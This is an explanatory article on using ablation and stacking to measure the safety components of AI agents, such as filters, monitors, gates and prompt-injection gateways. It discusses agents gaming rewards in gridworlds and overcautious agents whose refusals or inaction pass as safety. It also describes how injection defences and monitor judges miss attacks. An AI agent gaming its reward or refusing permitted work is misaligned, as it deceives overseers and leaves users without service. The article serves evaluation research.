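# Ablation and stacking: how to judge which safety components help or harm an agent

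## What do ablation and stacking measure?

In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of a system and measure how it performs without them. In stacking, they start with a bare system and add parts one at a time, measuring performance after each step. Researchers use both methods on AI agents with several safety components, which are parts of an agent or its training meant to prevent harm. A warehouse robot might train with a penalty for collisions and then work behind a filter that blocks dangerous movements. A language model that handles a company's invoices might have written rules, a program that monitors its actions, and an employee who approves large payments. Ablation and stacking are ways to find out which components are responsible for how well or badly the whole system works, but they can produce very different results for the same component in the same agent.

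### How an agent learns, and how researchers score it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated warehouse, is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards. Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) write *s* for the state, *a* for the action, *r* for the reward and π for the policy. A language-model agent fits the same description fairly well. Its state is the text it has read so far, its action is a message or a call to a tool such as a web browser, and the environment sends back the result.

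One attempt at the task, from start to end, is an episode. The total reward that the agent collects in an episode is its return. Many researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that an episode of T steps has the return

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. Once the agent had learned to reach the goal in 15 to 17 steps, its return hovered between 0.84 and 0.86. A slower agent would have a lower return because its reward would come later and be discounted more.

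That formula accounts for harm only if the reward does. Safety researchers therefore separately track the safety cost, which is a count or sum of the unsafe events in an episode. A robot that delivers forty boxes but hits three shelves has a high return and a safety cost of 3.

Two agents produced by the same training procedure can behave quite differently. Patterson and colleagues trace this to two sources. A neural network usually starts with random weights, so agents differ before they have seen any data, and each agent then learns from different experience. A seed is the number that starts these random choices, and a training run is one complete training of an agent from one seed. Patterson and colleagues compare a single agent to one laboratory rat, and the algorithm with all its settings fixed to the rat's subspecies. Testing one rat is not enough to judge the subspecies. An ablation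 that changes the training compares subspecies, so the unit to repeat is the training run, and a study with only one or two seeds can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### Five kinds of safety component

A reward penalty subtracts from the reward whenever an unsafe event occurs. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point for each box and loses 5 for each collision. Training then pushes the policy toward routes with few collisions, although a route with a collision can still score higher if it delivers enough extra boxes.

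A cost constraint is meant to rule out that bargain. Collisions count toward the separate safety cost, and training searches for the highest return among policies whose average cost stays under a limit, such as one collision in ten episodes. Penalties and constraints both shape the policy during training, so switching off the penalty on a finished robot changes nothing. To find out what the penalty did, a researcher has to train another robot without it.

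An action filter sits between the policy and the environment, where it checks each action just before it takes effect and replaces the unsafe ones. If the policy commands full speed while a person is standing a metre ahead, the filter sends the motors a stop. Engineers can switch a filter off on a finished agent, which makes the comparison much cheaper. (A filter may also run during training, and then it alters the experience from which the agent learns, so the cheap comparison no longer covers everything the filter did.)

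A monitor watches the agent's behaviour and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A gate holds an action back until a person or another program approves it. For the agent that pays invoices, a gate might hold every transfer above 500 dollars until an employee has looked at it.

A written safety rule is an instruction that a language model reads before it starts work, such as "never delete files outside the project folder". Nothing enforces the rule, so it prevents harm only to the extent that the model follows it, which nobody knows without measuring.

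### Baseline, full system and everything in between

In an ablation that studies k of an agent's safety components, the full system is the agent with all k switched on, and the baseline is the same agent with none of them. The word "baseline" has a looser meaning elsewhere. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises students to choose strong baselines, meaning the best rival methods that a new method ought to beat.

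A configuration is one particular set of components switched on. Write v(S) for the outcome that a researcher measures when the components in the set S are on and the others are off. The outcome might be a success rate, a return or a safety cost. Two differences then do most of the work in the literature:

- The add-one-in effect of component A is the change from adding A to the baseline: v(A alone) − v(nothing).
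- The leave-one-out effect of component A is the change from removing A from the full system: v(everything except A) − v(everything).

Add-one-in and leave-one-out effects have opposite signs, which often causes confusion. If the outcome is a success rate, a helpful component has a positive add-one-in effect because adding it raises the rate, and a negative leave-one-out effect because removing it lowers the rate.

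Each component is either on or off, so each added component can double the number of configurations, and k components give up to 2ᵏ. For example, a penalty, a filter and a monitor give eight: none of them, each one alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. The total is lower when some combinations make no sense, such as a gate that waits for a monitor's alarm in an agent with no monitor.

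Doubling gets expensive quickly. Krishnamachari puts the practical floor at ten seeds for each configuration and calls thirty comfortable. Taking the floor, and assuming that every configuration needs its own training, the bill looks like this:

| Components (k) | All configurations (2ᵏ) | Training runs at 10 seeds | Full system plus each removal (k + 1) | Training runs at 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
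| 2 | 4 | 40 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | 6 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,560 | 9 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 11 | 110 |

Each run can itself be large. Patterson and colleagues say researchers commonly test an agent on dozens of tasks, with the equivalent of 30 days of experience on each. Most studies therefore use only k + 1 configurations, usually the full system and the k versions of it that each lack one component. A stacking study also needs k + 1 configurations, but mostly different ones. It starts with the baseline and adds one component at a time until it reaches the full system. For safeguards that act only while the agent is working, such as a gate on payments, the researcher can reuse one trained model and run only new episodes. There is then less need to limit the number of configurations, though testing 1,024 of them still takes a lot of episodes.

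### One agent, two components, four numbers

Two components are enough to show the drawback of economising. The invented figures below give the percentage of episodes in which an agent completes its task and, for simplicity, include no random error from seeds.

| Configuration | Component A | Component B | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | off | off | 50 |
| A only | on | off | 60 |
| B only | off | on | 58 |
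| Full system | on | on | 59 |

Adding A to the baseline raises success by 10 points, from 50 to 60, but removing A from the full system lowers success by only 1 point, from 59 to 58. Adding B to the baseline raises success by 8 points, but removing B from the full system also raises success, by 1 point, from 59 to 60.

These results can be consistent if A and B prevent the same failures. Suppose most failed episodes end with the robot wedged against a shelf. A might be a filter that stops the robot before it reaches the shelf, and B a penalty that teaches it to steer around shelves. Either one prevents most of these failures, so adding the other prevents few more and still slows the robot slightly through hesitation or detours.

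A researcher who could afford only three of the four configurations would see one of the following:

| Study | Configurations measured | Finding for A | Finding for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | full system, A only, B only | removal loses 1 | removal gains 1 |
| Add-one-in | baseline, A only, B only | addition gains 10 | addition gains 8 |
| Stacking, A first | baseline, A only, full system | addition gains 10 | addition loses 1 |
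| Stacking, B first | baseline, B only, full system | addition gains 1 | addition gains 8 |

Every entry is subtracted correctly, but the studies support different conclusions. A reader of the leave-one-out study would conclude that the agent hardly needs either component. A reader of the add-one-in study would expect the two together to raise success to 68, but the actual figure is 59. Both stacking studies show the full system 9 points above the baseline, but each attributes nearly all of that gain to the component added first.

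So a claim about the contribution of A must specify which other components are on when A is added or removed. With two components, there are two possibilities, B off and B on. With k components there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations, because each of the others may be on or off, and A can have a different effect in each. An agent with five components has sixteen. The add-one-in effect is A's effect when all the others are off, and the leave-one-out effect is its effect when all the others are on. Most studies don't measure A's effect in the other fourteen combinations.

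Which number matters depends on the decision. An engineer who runs the full system and is considering dropping A should look at the loss of 1 point. One who has no safeguards yet and can add only one component should look at the gain of 10 points. Neither figure alone is enough to predict that dropping both components will reduce success to 50.

### From pigeons to speech recognition

Ablation is older than computing. In the early nineteenth century, the French physiologist Marie-Jean-Pierre Flourens cut away chosen parts of animals' nervous systems and watched what the animals could no longer do. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* credits him with pioneering this kind of methodical search for the regions that a behaviour needs. Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, report that he worked mainly on birds and that his experiments led him to link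 the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, to coordinated movement.

An English-language journal report, under the heading *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, described how Flourens removed a pigeon's cerebellum in successive layers. After the first slice the bird was a little weak and hesitant. By the middle layers it walked like a drunkard. Further cuts left it unable to walk, and in the end it tumbled about or lay flat. It still saw and heard very well, which helped distinguish a loss of coordination from a general collapse. Because the cuts were cumulative, the effect of removing a middle layer was its effect in a bird that had already lost the outer layers.

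Eling and Finger recount that the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, who had assigned the reproductive drive to the cerebellum, replied that ablation was imprecise and led to misguided conclusions. Gall was defending his own theory, but Flourens had a related worry. His animals died soon after the operation, and *Where did the motor function of the cerebellum come from?* describes his hope that better surgery would let him distinguish the effects of losing the cerebellum from the complications of the operation. Software has a similar problem, because removing one component can break another next to it.

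Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, brought the term "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. These systems combined many hand-built parts, and engineers who understood each part still could not tell how much it added to the whole. Speech researchers soon went beyond removing one part at a time. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) took four design choices with two options each, such as whether to use context checks when setting priorities. He tested all sixteen combinations, the complete 2ᵏ study for k = 4, with 60 simulated utterances, and analysed the interactions between the choices as well as their separate effects.

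Machine learning also took up the physiologists' vocabulary. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, Langley (1988) recommended studying a learning system through "lesions", which means running it with and without a given component and measuring the difference. He wrote that if a component does not aid the overall learning process, "then it can be safely ...". That advice holds for removing a single component. In the example of A and B above, a researcher who ignored a one-point drop in success would approve each removal separately and leave the agent with neither component, back at 50. Testing all combinations of components, which Langley also recommended, would prevent this mistake. He expected the field's most surprising and interesting results to come from interactions.

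## Which outcomes decide whether a component helps or harms?

Task success was the only score in the example of components A and B, but an agent can complete its task and still do a lot of harm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, cites tests of robot policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of episodes. A researcher who removed a safeguard from one of these robots and measured only task success could miss most of the safeguard's effect.

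### Why return is not enough

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds that score the same behaviour in two ways. One score is the usual reward. The other, the performance function, measures what the designers actually wanted, and the agent never sees it.

In one environment, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and its performance is its net clockwise progress around the track. A boat that shuffles back and forth over a single arrow tile collects as much reward as one that sails the whole course, so a component that stopped the shuffling would have no effect on return. In another environment, the agent loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal, and a box blocks its path. Taking the short route pushes the box into a spot from which the agent cannot retrieve it, which lowers performance by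 5 or 10 points but doesn't change the reward. A component that taught the agent the longer route would lower its return by a point for every extra step, so it would look harmful in an ablation scored on return.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In four of the worlds, including the two above, both algorithms earned high reward but scored poorly on performance. Outside a toy world, nobody can write down the full performance function, so evaluators have to use a task measure together with the safety cost instead.

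Return is especially misleading when the component under study is a reward penalty. Without discounting, the warehouse robot that delivers 40 boxes and hits 3 shelves has a return of 40 with the penalty off and 25 with it on, even though its behavior is the same. Scoring every configuration by the same measures, such as boxes delivered and collisions, avoids this problem, whatever reward each agent trained on.

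### Three rules for combining task and safety results

With two measures, a component can improve one and worsen the other. Take an action filter that makes the warehouse robot more careful and slower, with these invented averages per episode:

| Configuration | Boxes delivered | Collisions | Score at 2 boxes per collision | Score at 5 boxes per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 40 | 3 | 34 | 25 |
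| Filter on | 34 | 1 | 32 | 29 |

The last two columns use a weighted sum, boxes − w × collisions, where w is the number of deliveries that one collision cancels out. A manager who counts only the time needed to restack a shelf might choose w = 2, and then the filter harms the robot by 2 points. A manager who also counts broken stock might choose w = 5, and then the same filter helps by 4. Both choices are reasonable. The filter prevents 2 collisions but reduces deliveries by 6 boxes, so it helps only if w is above 3. This break-even figure is more useful than either score because readers can compare it with their own value of w.

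A cost limit replaces the weight with a threshold d. Among the configurations whose cost stays within d, the one with the highest return ranks first. With a limit of 1 collision per episode, only the robot with the filter qualifies. With a limit of 4, both robots qualify, and the one without the filter ranks first because it delivers more boxes. With a limit of 0.5, neither qualifies, so the rule gives no ranking. A cost limit suits cases where a regulator or a contract has already fixed an acceptable level of harm. Otherwise someone has to pick d, which is as much a judgement as picking w.

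The two-axis comparison requires neither choice. A component helps outright if it improves one measure without worsening the other, and harms outright if it worsens one without improving the other. Any other component, including the filter, is a trade-off. This rule often gives no verdict, but any verdict it does give holds for all positive weights.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, report what looks like outright help. Their agent carried out requests in a company's customer-management software. With all its safety layers on, it completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With three layers off together, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong record. The layers improved completion partly because they returned specific error messages, which the model used to correct its requests. But a person had to step in during 8 of the 25 tasks with the layers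 on and in none with them off. Add human labour as a third axis and outright help turns into a trade-off. (Each task ran once per configuration, so the difference of two unsafe outcomes is thin evidence anyway.)

Sohail and Haider also multiply the two results into one score, completion rate × (1 − unsafe rate), which gives 92% for the full system and 62.6% with the layers off. This formula has no explicit weights, but it still determines how much extra completion can offset unsafe actions. An agent that completes every task and acts unsafely in 40% of them scores 60%, while one that completes 55% and never acts unsafely scores 55%. The score therefore ranks the first agent higher, although few people would want it handling their customer records.

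### One row per component, one column per measure

A researcher can postpone choosing a rule by reporting a table with a row for each component and a column for each outcome. Each cell shows how much the outcome changes when the component is removed or altered. Readers can then apply their own weights or limits. Sohail and Haider designed such a table, which they call a marginal contribution matrix, but left the separate removals needed to fill it to future work.

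*AttriGuard* (2026) supplies a filled one. AttriGuard is a defence for language-model agents that may meet planted instructions in the material they read. It tones down the commands in that material and uses the toned-down version to check whether the agent's next tool call really follows from the user's request. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the default defence:

| Variant | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
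|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker toning-down | +5.9 | +2.6 | +12.2 |
| Stronger toning-down | −2.9 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Agent works only from toned-down text | −8.8 | −12.6 | 0 |

The weaker setting is a trade-off of the same kind as the warehouse filter. The other two variants match the default in the last column, where the default had already reached zero and could not improve, but the third variant is much worse in the task columns. Another variant, without an instruction about scheduling, completed 2.6 points fewer tasks under attack than the default and let through 0.4% of attacks instead of none. Doing worse on both measures is outright harm by the two-axis rule, although the change in attack success is so small that it may be noise.

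### Agents that avoid harm by doing nothing

A filter that blocked every action would bring the safety cost to zero, so it would rank as the best component in a table with only safety columns, even though the agent could do nothing.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight phone-operating agents at risky moments taken from real app use, and scored 684 of those moments in their main analysis. In one example, a user asks for a song that requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to stop and ask the user, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe". An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen also avoids spending money, but it hasn't shown any judgement.

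| Agent | Unsafe action (%) | Safe action (%) | Nothing useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM 9B | 9.5 | 19.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 62.0 | 27.6 |

Judged only by its unsafe actions, AutoGLM 9B is slightly safer than the other model. It was harmless at 90.5% of the risky moments, but it chose the safe action at only 19.0%. Tang and colleagues warn that such harmlessness may disappear once the model gets better at operating a phone. The same confusion can arise in an ablation. If a component garbles the agent's view of the screen, unsafe actions may fall only because the agent takes fewer effective actions of any kind.

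Measuring task success exposes this, provided the test includes tasks the agent can complete safely. *OSGuard* (2026) adds hazards to existing computer tasks, keeps a safe route to completion, and checks success and safety separately. *BARC-Bench* (2026) separates safe completion from deferral, where the agent stops and asks the user, and counts only the former as success. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) pairs each risky task with a second version that supplies the missing permission or information. If the agent fails that version too, its failure to act in the risky one is poor evidence of caution.

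*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, examines whether a headline metric can favour a model that treats every case the same. Before running an ablation, researchers can check their own metric for this problem by scoring an imaginary agent that refuses every request. If that agent scores well, the study needs another measure.

### When every refusal counts as a pass

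In *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, Yin (2026) studied an agent that moves cryptocurrency on public ledgers, where nobody can reverse a completed transfer. Seven safety rules, enforced mostly by software checks, constrain the language model. Yin tested the agent on 60 prompts designed to provoke known failures. When the expected outcome was anything other than a completed transaction, any refusal, preview or clarifying question counted as a pass.

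There is a good argument for that scoring. A user who asks the agent to "move my stables somewhere safer" hasn't said which coins to move or where to send them. The agent should ask, but on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks, an agent that guessed would score higher than one that asked.

The trouble starts when the same scoring has to reveal what one component contributes. Yin switched off two rules separately. One checks that the wallet holds enough money before the agent signs a transaction, and the other stops the agent from claiming success until the ledger confirms it. These are the percentages of prompts passed:

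| Language model | All rules on | Balance check off | Ledger confirmation off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60.0 | 61.7 | 56.7 |

One prompt is worth 1.7 points, so no removal changed the result by more than two prompts. Yin says the effects of both ablations were too small for 60 prompts to detect and gives two reasons. The first is that the agent could still look up balances with a different tool. The second is the scoring, which passes a prompt if the balance check stops a transfer, but also if the check is off and the agent asks an unnecessary question instead. The figures therefore can't distinguish a useless check from a useful one whose absence was hidden by the refusals, and Yin does not offer them as estimates of what each rule contributes.

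Narrower tests gave much clearer results. Yin tested five other rules against small programs that imitated the failures each rule should stop. Switching off a rule cut the passes from 20 out of 20 to between 5 and 8 for three of the rules, and to none for the other two. The same author wrote the programs and the rules, so the tests show that each rule works on chosen inputs, but not how often it is needed in practice.

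The refusal rule also affects the value of the whole set. Claude passed 10.2% of the prompts without the safety rules and 81.7% with them. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite rose only from 56.7% to 60.0%, because without any rules it already declined to attempt a transaction on 46 of the 60 prompts. The runs without rules recorded only the model's first response, so they measure what it tried to do, not what would have happened. Yin did not measure how often each configuration refused legitimate requests, so we can't tell whether Gemini was being prudent or would have been just as reluctant to pay a valid bill.

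### Whether asking a human counts as a catch

Some monitors can pass an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much this option affects the results. The study tested a set of fixed rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Of those 560, one judge sent 47 to a person, the other three sent between 2 and 17 each, and the fixed rules sent 3.

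Yang scored everything twice. The lenient scoring counts a request for review as a catch, since the action did not run. The strict scoring counts it as a miss, since the monitor itself did not stop the action. Yang reports that five conclusions reversed between the two, always to the advantage of the judge that deferred most when review counted as a catch. Four of them were:

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
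|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the deferring judge missed | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it added to the catches of three other judges | 21 | 13 |
| Significant results in 12 comparisons of pairs of monitors | 6 | 12 |

The fifth concerned joint misses, where the apparent benefit of pairing judges from different companies shrank by about half. "Reversed" is a strong word for some of these, since a judge that adds 13 catches is still useful, and the number of significant comparisons rose from six to twelve with none in the opposite direction. The first row is more serious because the most accurate judge becomes an ordinary one.

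Which scoring is right depends on whether a human reviewer exists, and Yang had no data on one. The two scorings do at least mark the limits. The deferring judge allowed about 8 harmful actions outright and sent 47 to review. If reviewers stop a fraction q of what they receive, the miss rate is

(8 + 47(1 − q)) / 560.

That comes to 1.4% with perfect reviewers (q = 1), 3.1% with reviewers who stop four in five harmful actions (q = 0.8), and 9.8% with nobody reading the queue (q = 0). An engineer deciding whether to add or remove this judge needs a value for q from the actual workplace, and should also count the harmless actions in the queue, because they take up reviewers' time.

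### When in training to take the measurement

For components that act during training, the judgment can also depend on when the researcher measures outcomes. In one of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, a robot is supposed to cross an island without touching the water, even while it is learning. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. A filter that prevented those steps might not change the finished policy, in which case its benefit would appear only in the total number of steps into the water during training.

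Rankings by task results can also change with the length of training, although researchers had assumed that the algorithms that did best in long training would also do best in short training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared algorithms on Atari video games after 100,000 interactions and over training runs of up to 200 million frames. In the short runs, an older and simpler design called the dueling architecture had a median score of 0.23, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. C51, a more complex algorithm developed for long training, had a median of 0.09, but its mean was slightly higher, at 0.31 against 0.29.

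The assumption had already inflated the measured gain from an added component. DRQ adds image augmentation to a dueling agent, training it on altered copies of its images. Its developers compared it with a version of Rainbow, an algorithm from the long-training tradition, and reported a gain of 82%. Korkmaz compared it with the dueling agent alone, the proper baseline for an add-one-in effect, and found a gain of 11%. A later reimplementation of DRQ did worse than the dueling agent.

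Korkmaz also offers a theoretical reason for such reversals. Regret is the reward an agent loses, over all its training episodes, by not yet acting optimally. For a certain family of learning problems, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over K episodes grows roughly as

d√K + √d · ε · K,

where d measures the size of the model and ε the error that remains however long it trains. A small model has a low d and a high ε. Early on the first term dominates and the small model wins, but the second term grows faster and eventually favours the large one. With invented values of d = 25 and ε = 0.02 for the small model, and d = 100 and ε = 0.001 for the large one, the regrets after 10,000 episodes are 3,500 and 10,100. After a million episodes they are 125,000 and 110,000.

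Korkmaz's phrase "completely reversed" describes theoretical curves of this kind, not the Atari scores. The Atari experiments support the weaker claim that a ranking from one training length may fail at another. They also measured game scores, not safety, so they can't show how often a penalty or a constraint changes from harmful to helpful as training goes on. A collision penalty could make a robot move so cautiously early in training that it delivers almost nothing, but the same robot might later find routes that are both quick and clear. A researcher who stopped early would blame the penalty for lost deliveries that longer training would have recovered. Recording boxes delivered and collisions at regular intervals in every configuration takes little effort, and it would show whether the curves cross before the amount of training that the deployed robot will get.

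## What exactly should be switched off, and what should take its place?

Suppose an engineer wants to know what the payment gate contributes to the invoice agent. "Switching off the gate" could mean that transfers above 500 dollars go straight through, that the agent refuses them all, or that they wait in a queue nobody reads. Each choice produces a different number of fraudulent payments and unpaid bills. A table row labelled "without gate" doesn't show which one the engineer tested.

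### Four operations that researchers call ablation

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, distinguish four operations that researchers report as ablation. Applied to the payment gate, they look like this:

| Operation | What the engineer does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the gate, so large transfers go to whatever handles them next | How does the agent do without the gate and everything that comes with it? |
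| Substitution | Keeps the gate but fixes its answer at "approve" or at "reject" | How much do the gate's answers matter? |
| Repair | Fixes a fault, such as a screen that hides the payee's name from the employee | Would the agent do better if the gate worked as designed? |
| Transplant | Puts a more skilled reviewer in the same position | Would a better component help here at all? |

Deletion removes the reviewer's judgement, the rule that picks out transfers above 500 dollars, and the rule for transfers that nobody has answered. Substitution keeps both rules and changes only the reviewer's answer.

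### One component, switched off in three ways

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tried all four operations on BARBICAN, a gateway that their own research group built. The gateway inspects the text passing between a language model and its tools and blocks what looks like an attack. Checks that need little compute settle most cases. Borderline prompts go to an arbitrator, a small neural network that labels them "malicious" or "benign". BARBICAN is fail-closed, meaning it blocks any prompt still unresolved at the end.

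The test used 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. With everything on, the gateway caught 80.7% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts, and 96.8% of those were attacks. The effect of deleting it depended on what happened to these prompts:

| Meaning of "off" | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| The gateway allows the prompts, subject to later checks | 674 |
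| The prompts stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks them unless a release rule applies | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as malicious, its own fallback when the arbitrator is unavailable | 12 |

When the gateway allowed the prompts, a later check still blocked 6,767 of them and 686 got through. With the arbitrator on, only 12 had got through, so 674 decisions changed. All but one were attacks, and the detection rate fell to 75.3%. A conventional ablation table would show that drop, and the arbitrator would get credit for catching 673 attacks. Under the fallback, switching off the arbitrator improved the gateway, which now blocked 12 attacks that the arbitrator had let through. The largest number of changed decisions is 56 times the smallest, for the same component and the same prompts.

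The substitution results were much less ambiguous. Fixing the answer at "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while fixing it at "benign" changed 140, all for the worse.

### Why the arbitrator could change at most 152 decisions

The two substitutions together changed 152 decisions, and no arbitrator could have changed more. The reason is that a benign answer doesn't release a prompt in BARBICAN unless a release rule also allows it. The argument takes four steps:

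1. Let B be the set of prompts that reach the arbitrator. It gives no answer on any other prompt, so it can't affect the outcome there.
2. Let A be the prompts in B that the gateway would release after a benign answer.
3. For a prompt in B but outside A, the gateway blocks after a malicious answer, and also after a benign one, because the prompt stays unresolved. The answer makes no difference.
4. Two arbitrators can therefore produce different outcomes only on prompts in A, however good or bad they are. They can differ on at most |A| decisions, where |A| is the number of prompts in A.

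Measuring |A| takes one extra run. The researcher fixes the answer at "benign" and counts how many prompts from B the gateway releases. In BARBICAN the count was 152 out of 7,453.

There is also a limit on how much a better arbitrator could improve the results. An arbitrator that always answers "malicious" makes the gateway block everything in A, so a better one can gain only by releasing the harmless prompts there. An arbitrator that always answers "benign" releases everything in A, so a better one can gain only by stopping the attacks there. Over the better of these two constants, the gain in correct decisions is at most

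min(|A_harmless|, |A_attacks|).

All 152 prompts in A were attacks, so this limit was zero. About 237 harmless prompts reached the arbitrator, but the release rules kept them all blocked regardless of its output. A perfect classifier therefore could not have done better than one that labelled every prompt "malicious".

The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the release rules may depend on whether the arbitrator answers "benign" or "malicious", but not on its confidence. Second, the arbitrator must not affect prompts that never reach it. Third, the gateway must not carry anything over from one prompt to the next, as an invoice agent would if it lowered its payment limit after each rejection. BARBICAN has one rule that breaks the third assumption, but it affected at most one decision in the runs on the arbitrator.

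### A better classifier in the same place

A wrong setting garbled the text the arbitrator received, and it ranked prompts worse than chance. Ranking is often measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the prompts that reached the arbitrator, fixing the setting raised its AUC from 0.37 to 0.79, but the gateway's detection rate fell slightly, from 80.7% to 80.3%. The repaired arbitrator labeled prompts "benign" more often, and in traffic that was 97% attacks, 93% of those labels were wrong. The gateway released 53 of the prompts, all of them attacks.

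Next, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş swapped in a stronger public classifier, Prompt Guard 2, which had an AUC of 0.92 on the same traffic. It changed only 16 of the 25,000 decisions, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, a difference small enough to be chance. It correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts that the gateway blocked anyway. When they instead put the classifier in an earlier stage, which helps decide what reaches the arbitrator, it changed 1,015 decisions, raised detection to 81.3% and cut wrongful blocks to 3.7%. Using it in both places lowered detection to 75.9%, so a strong component that has little effect in one position can still do harm there once the components around it change.

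Arbitrators can still be useful. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a gateway built from public classifiers, where 48% of the prompts reaching the arbitrator were attacks. The arbitrator could release 2,009 of the prompts that reached it by answering "benign", and 1,231 of those were harmless. It beat the better constant answer by 519 decisions. In an earlier version of BARBICAN, the arbitrator could affect 4,735 decisions, but that number dropped to about 150 after the developers removed test prompts from another component's memory, so an ablation result for one component can go out of date when engineers change a different one.

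Most of this evidence comes from a single system whose developers also chose the experiments, and the tests classified prompts instead of running agents through whole tasks. The derivation of the bound doesn't depend on who built the gateway, though, and the code of SafeHarness, an independently built defence, has the same structure. There, a text pattern raises the alarm before a language model gives its opinion, so the opinion cannot cancel the alarm. (The model also rewrites the text passed to the agent, which may be useful and which nobody tested here.)

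Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then looked at how developers had evaluated 19 layered defences, including an earlier gateway of their own. Sixteen evaluations removed or isolated components. Five tried another model in some stage, but none tried a constant answer. None reported what share of the prompts reaching a later stage were attacks, and only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage. The sample isn't a systematic review, and a language model helped to code it, but the omissions matter because two runs with constant answers would take little effort for most of these systems.

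### Choosing the constant

If a component answers yes or no, a researcher can try both answers. Other components produce a number. Suppose a proximity monitor sends the warehouse robot a value from 0, when nobody is near, to 1, when someone is within reach. Replacing the value with 0 gives the robot false information whenever a person is close, rather than just withholding information, and the robot speeds up.

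Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage caused by replacing a part's output in a neural network. The network loses what the part would have contributed, and the replacement value passes false information to the parts that use it. Only the lost contribution measures the part's importance. Zero is a popular replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral inside a language model.

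Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant that does the least damage. If L measures how far the altered model's output is from the original's, they choose

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the part fixed at a, original model).

They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median part of the network, replacing its output with the best constant caused 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average value, and 18% as much as using its value on another random sentence. Like zero, the best constant carries no information about the sentence, so 89% of the damage under zero came from the misleading replacement, and a researcher who used zero would have overstated that part's importance ninefold.

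The same search works for the proximity monitor, with the task and safety measures replacing L. The researcher should choose the constant on one set of episodes and report the result on another, because the constant will look slightly too good on the episodes used to choose it.

### Removing a part after training, or training without it

Li and Janson keep the rest of the network as it is, so they find out whether the trained model relies on the part. Whether the part mattered to learning is a separate question, and answering it requires training another agent without the part. For an action filter that runs during training, the two can give quite different answers. These are invented collisions per episode:

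| | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Trained without the filter | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Removing the filter after training adds 4.2 collisions, while training a robot without it from the start adds only 2.2. The robot that trained with the filter never experienced the collisions the filter prevented, so it never learned to avoid them. This kind of reliance is one of the main concerns in run time assurance, the engineering study of such filters.

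A company whose filter might fail on the warehouse floor needs the 5.0 figure. A team deciding whether to include the filter in its next training programme should compare the whole rows, and may well decide that the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 isn't worth the effort, provided the filter stays on in use. If both experiments are called "ablation of the filter", readers can't tell which decision the result can inform.

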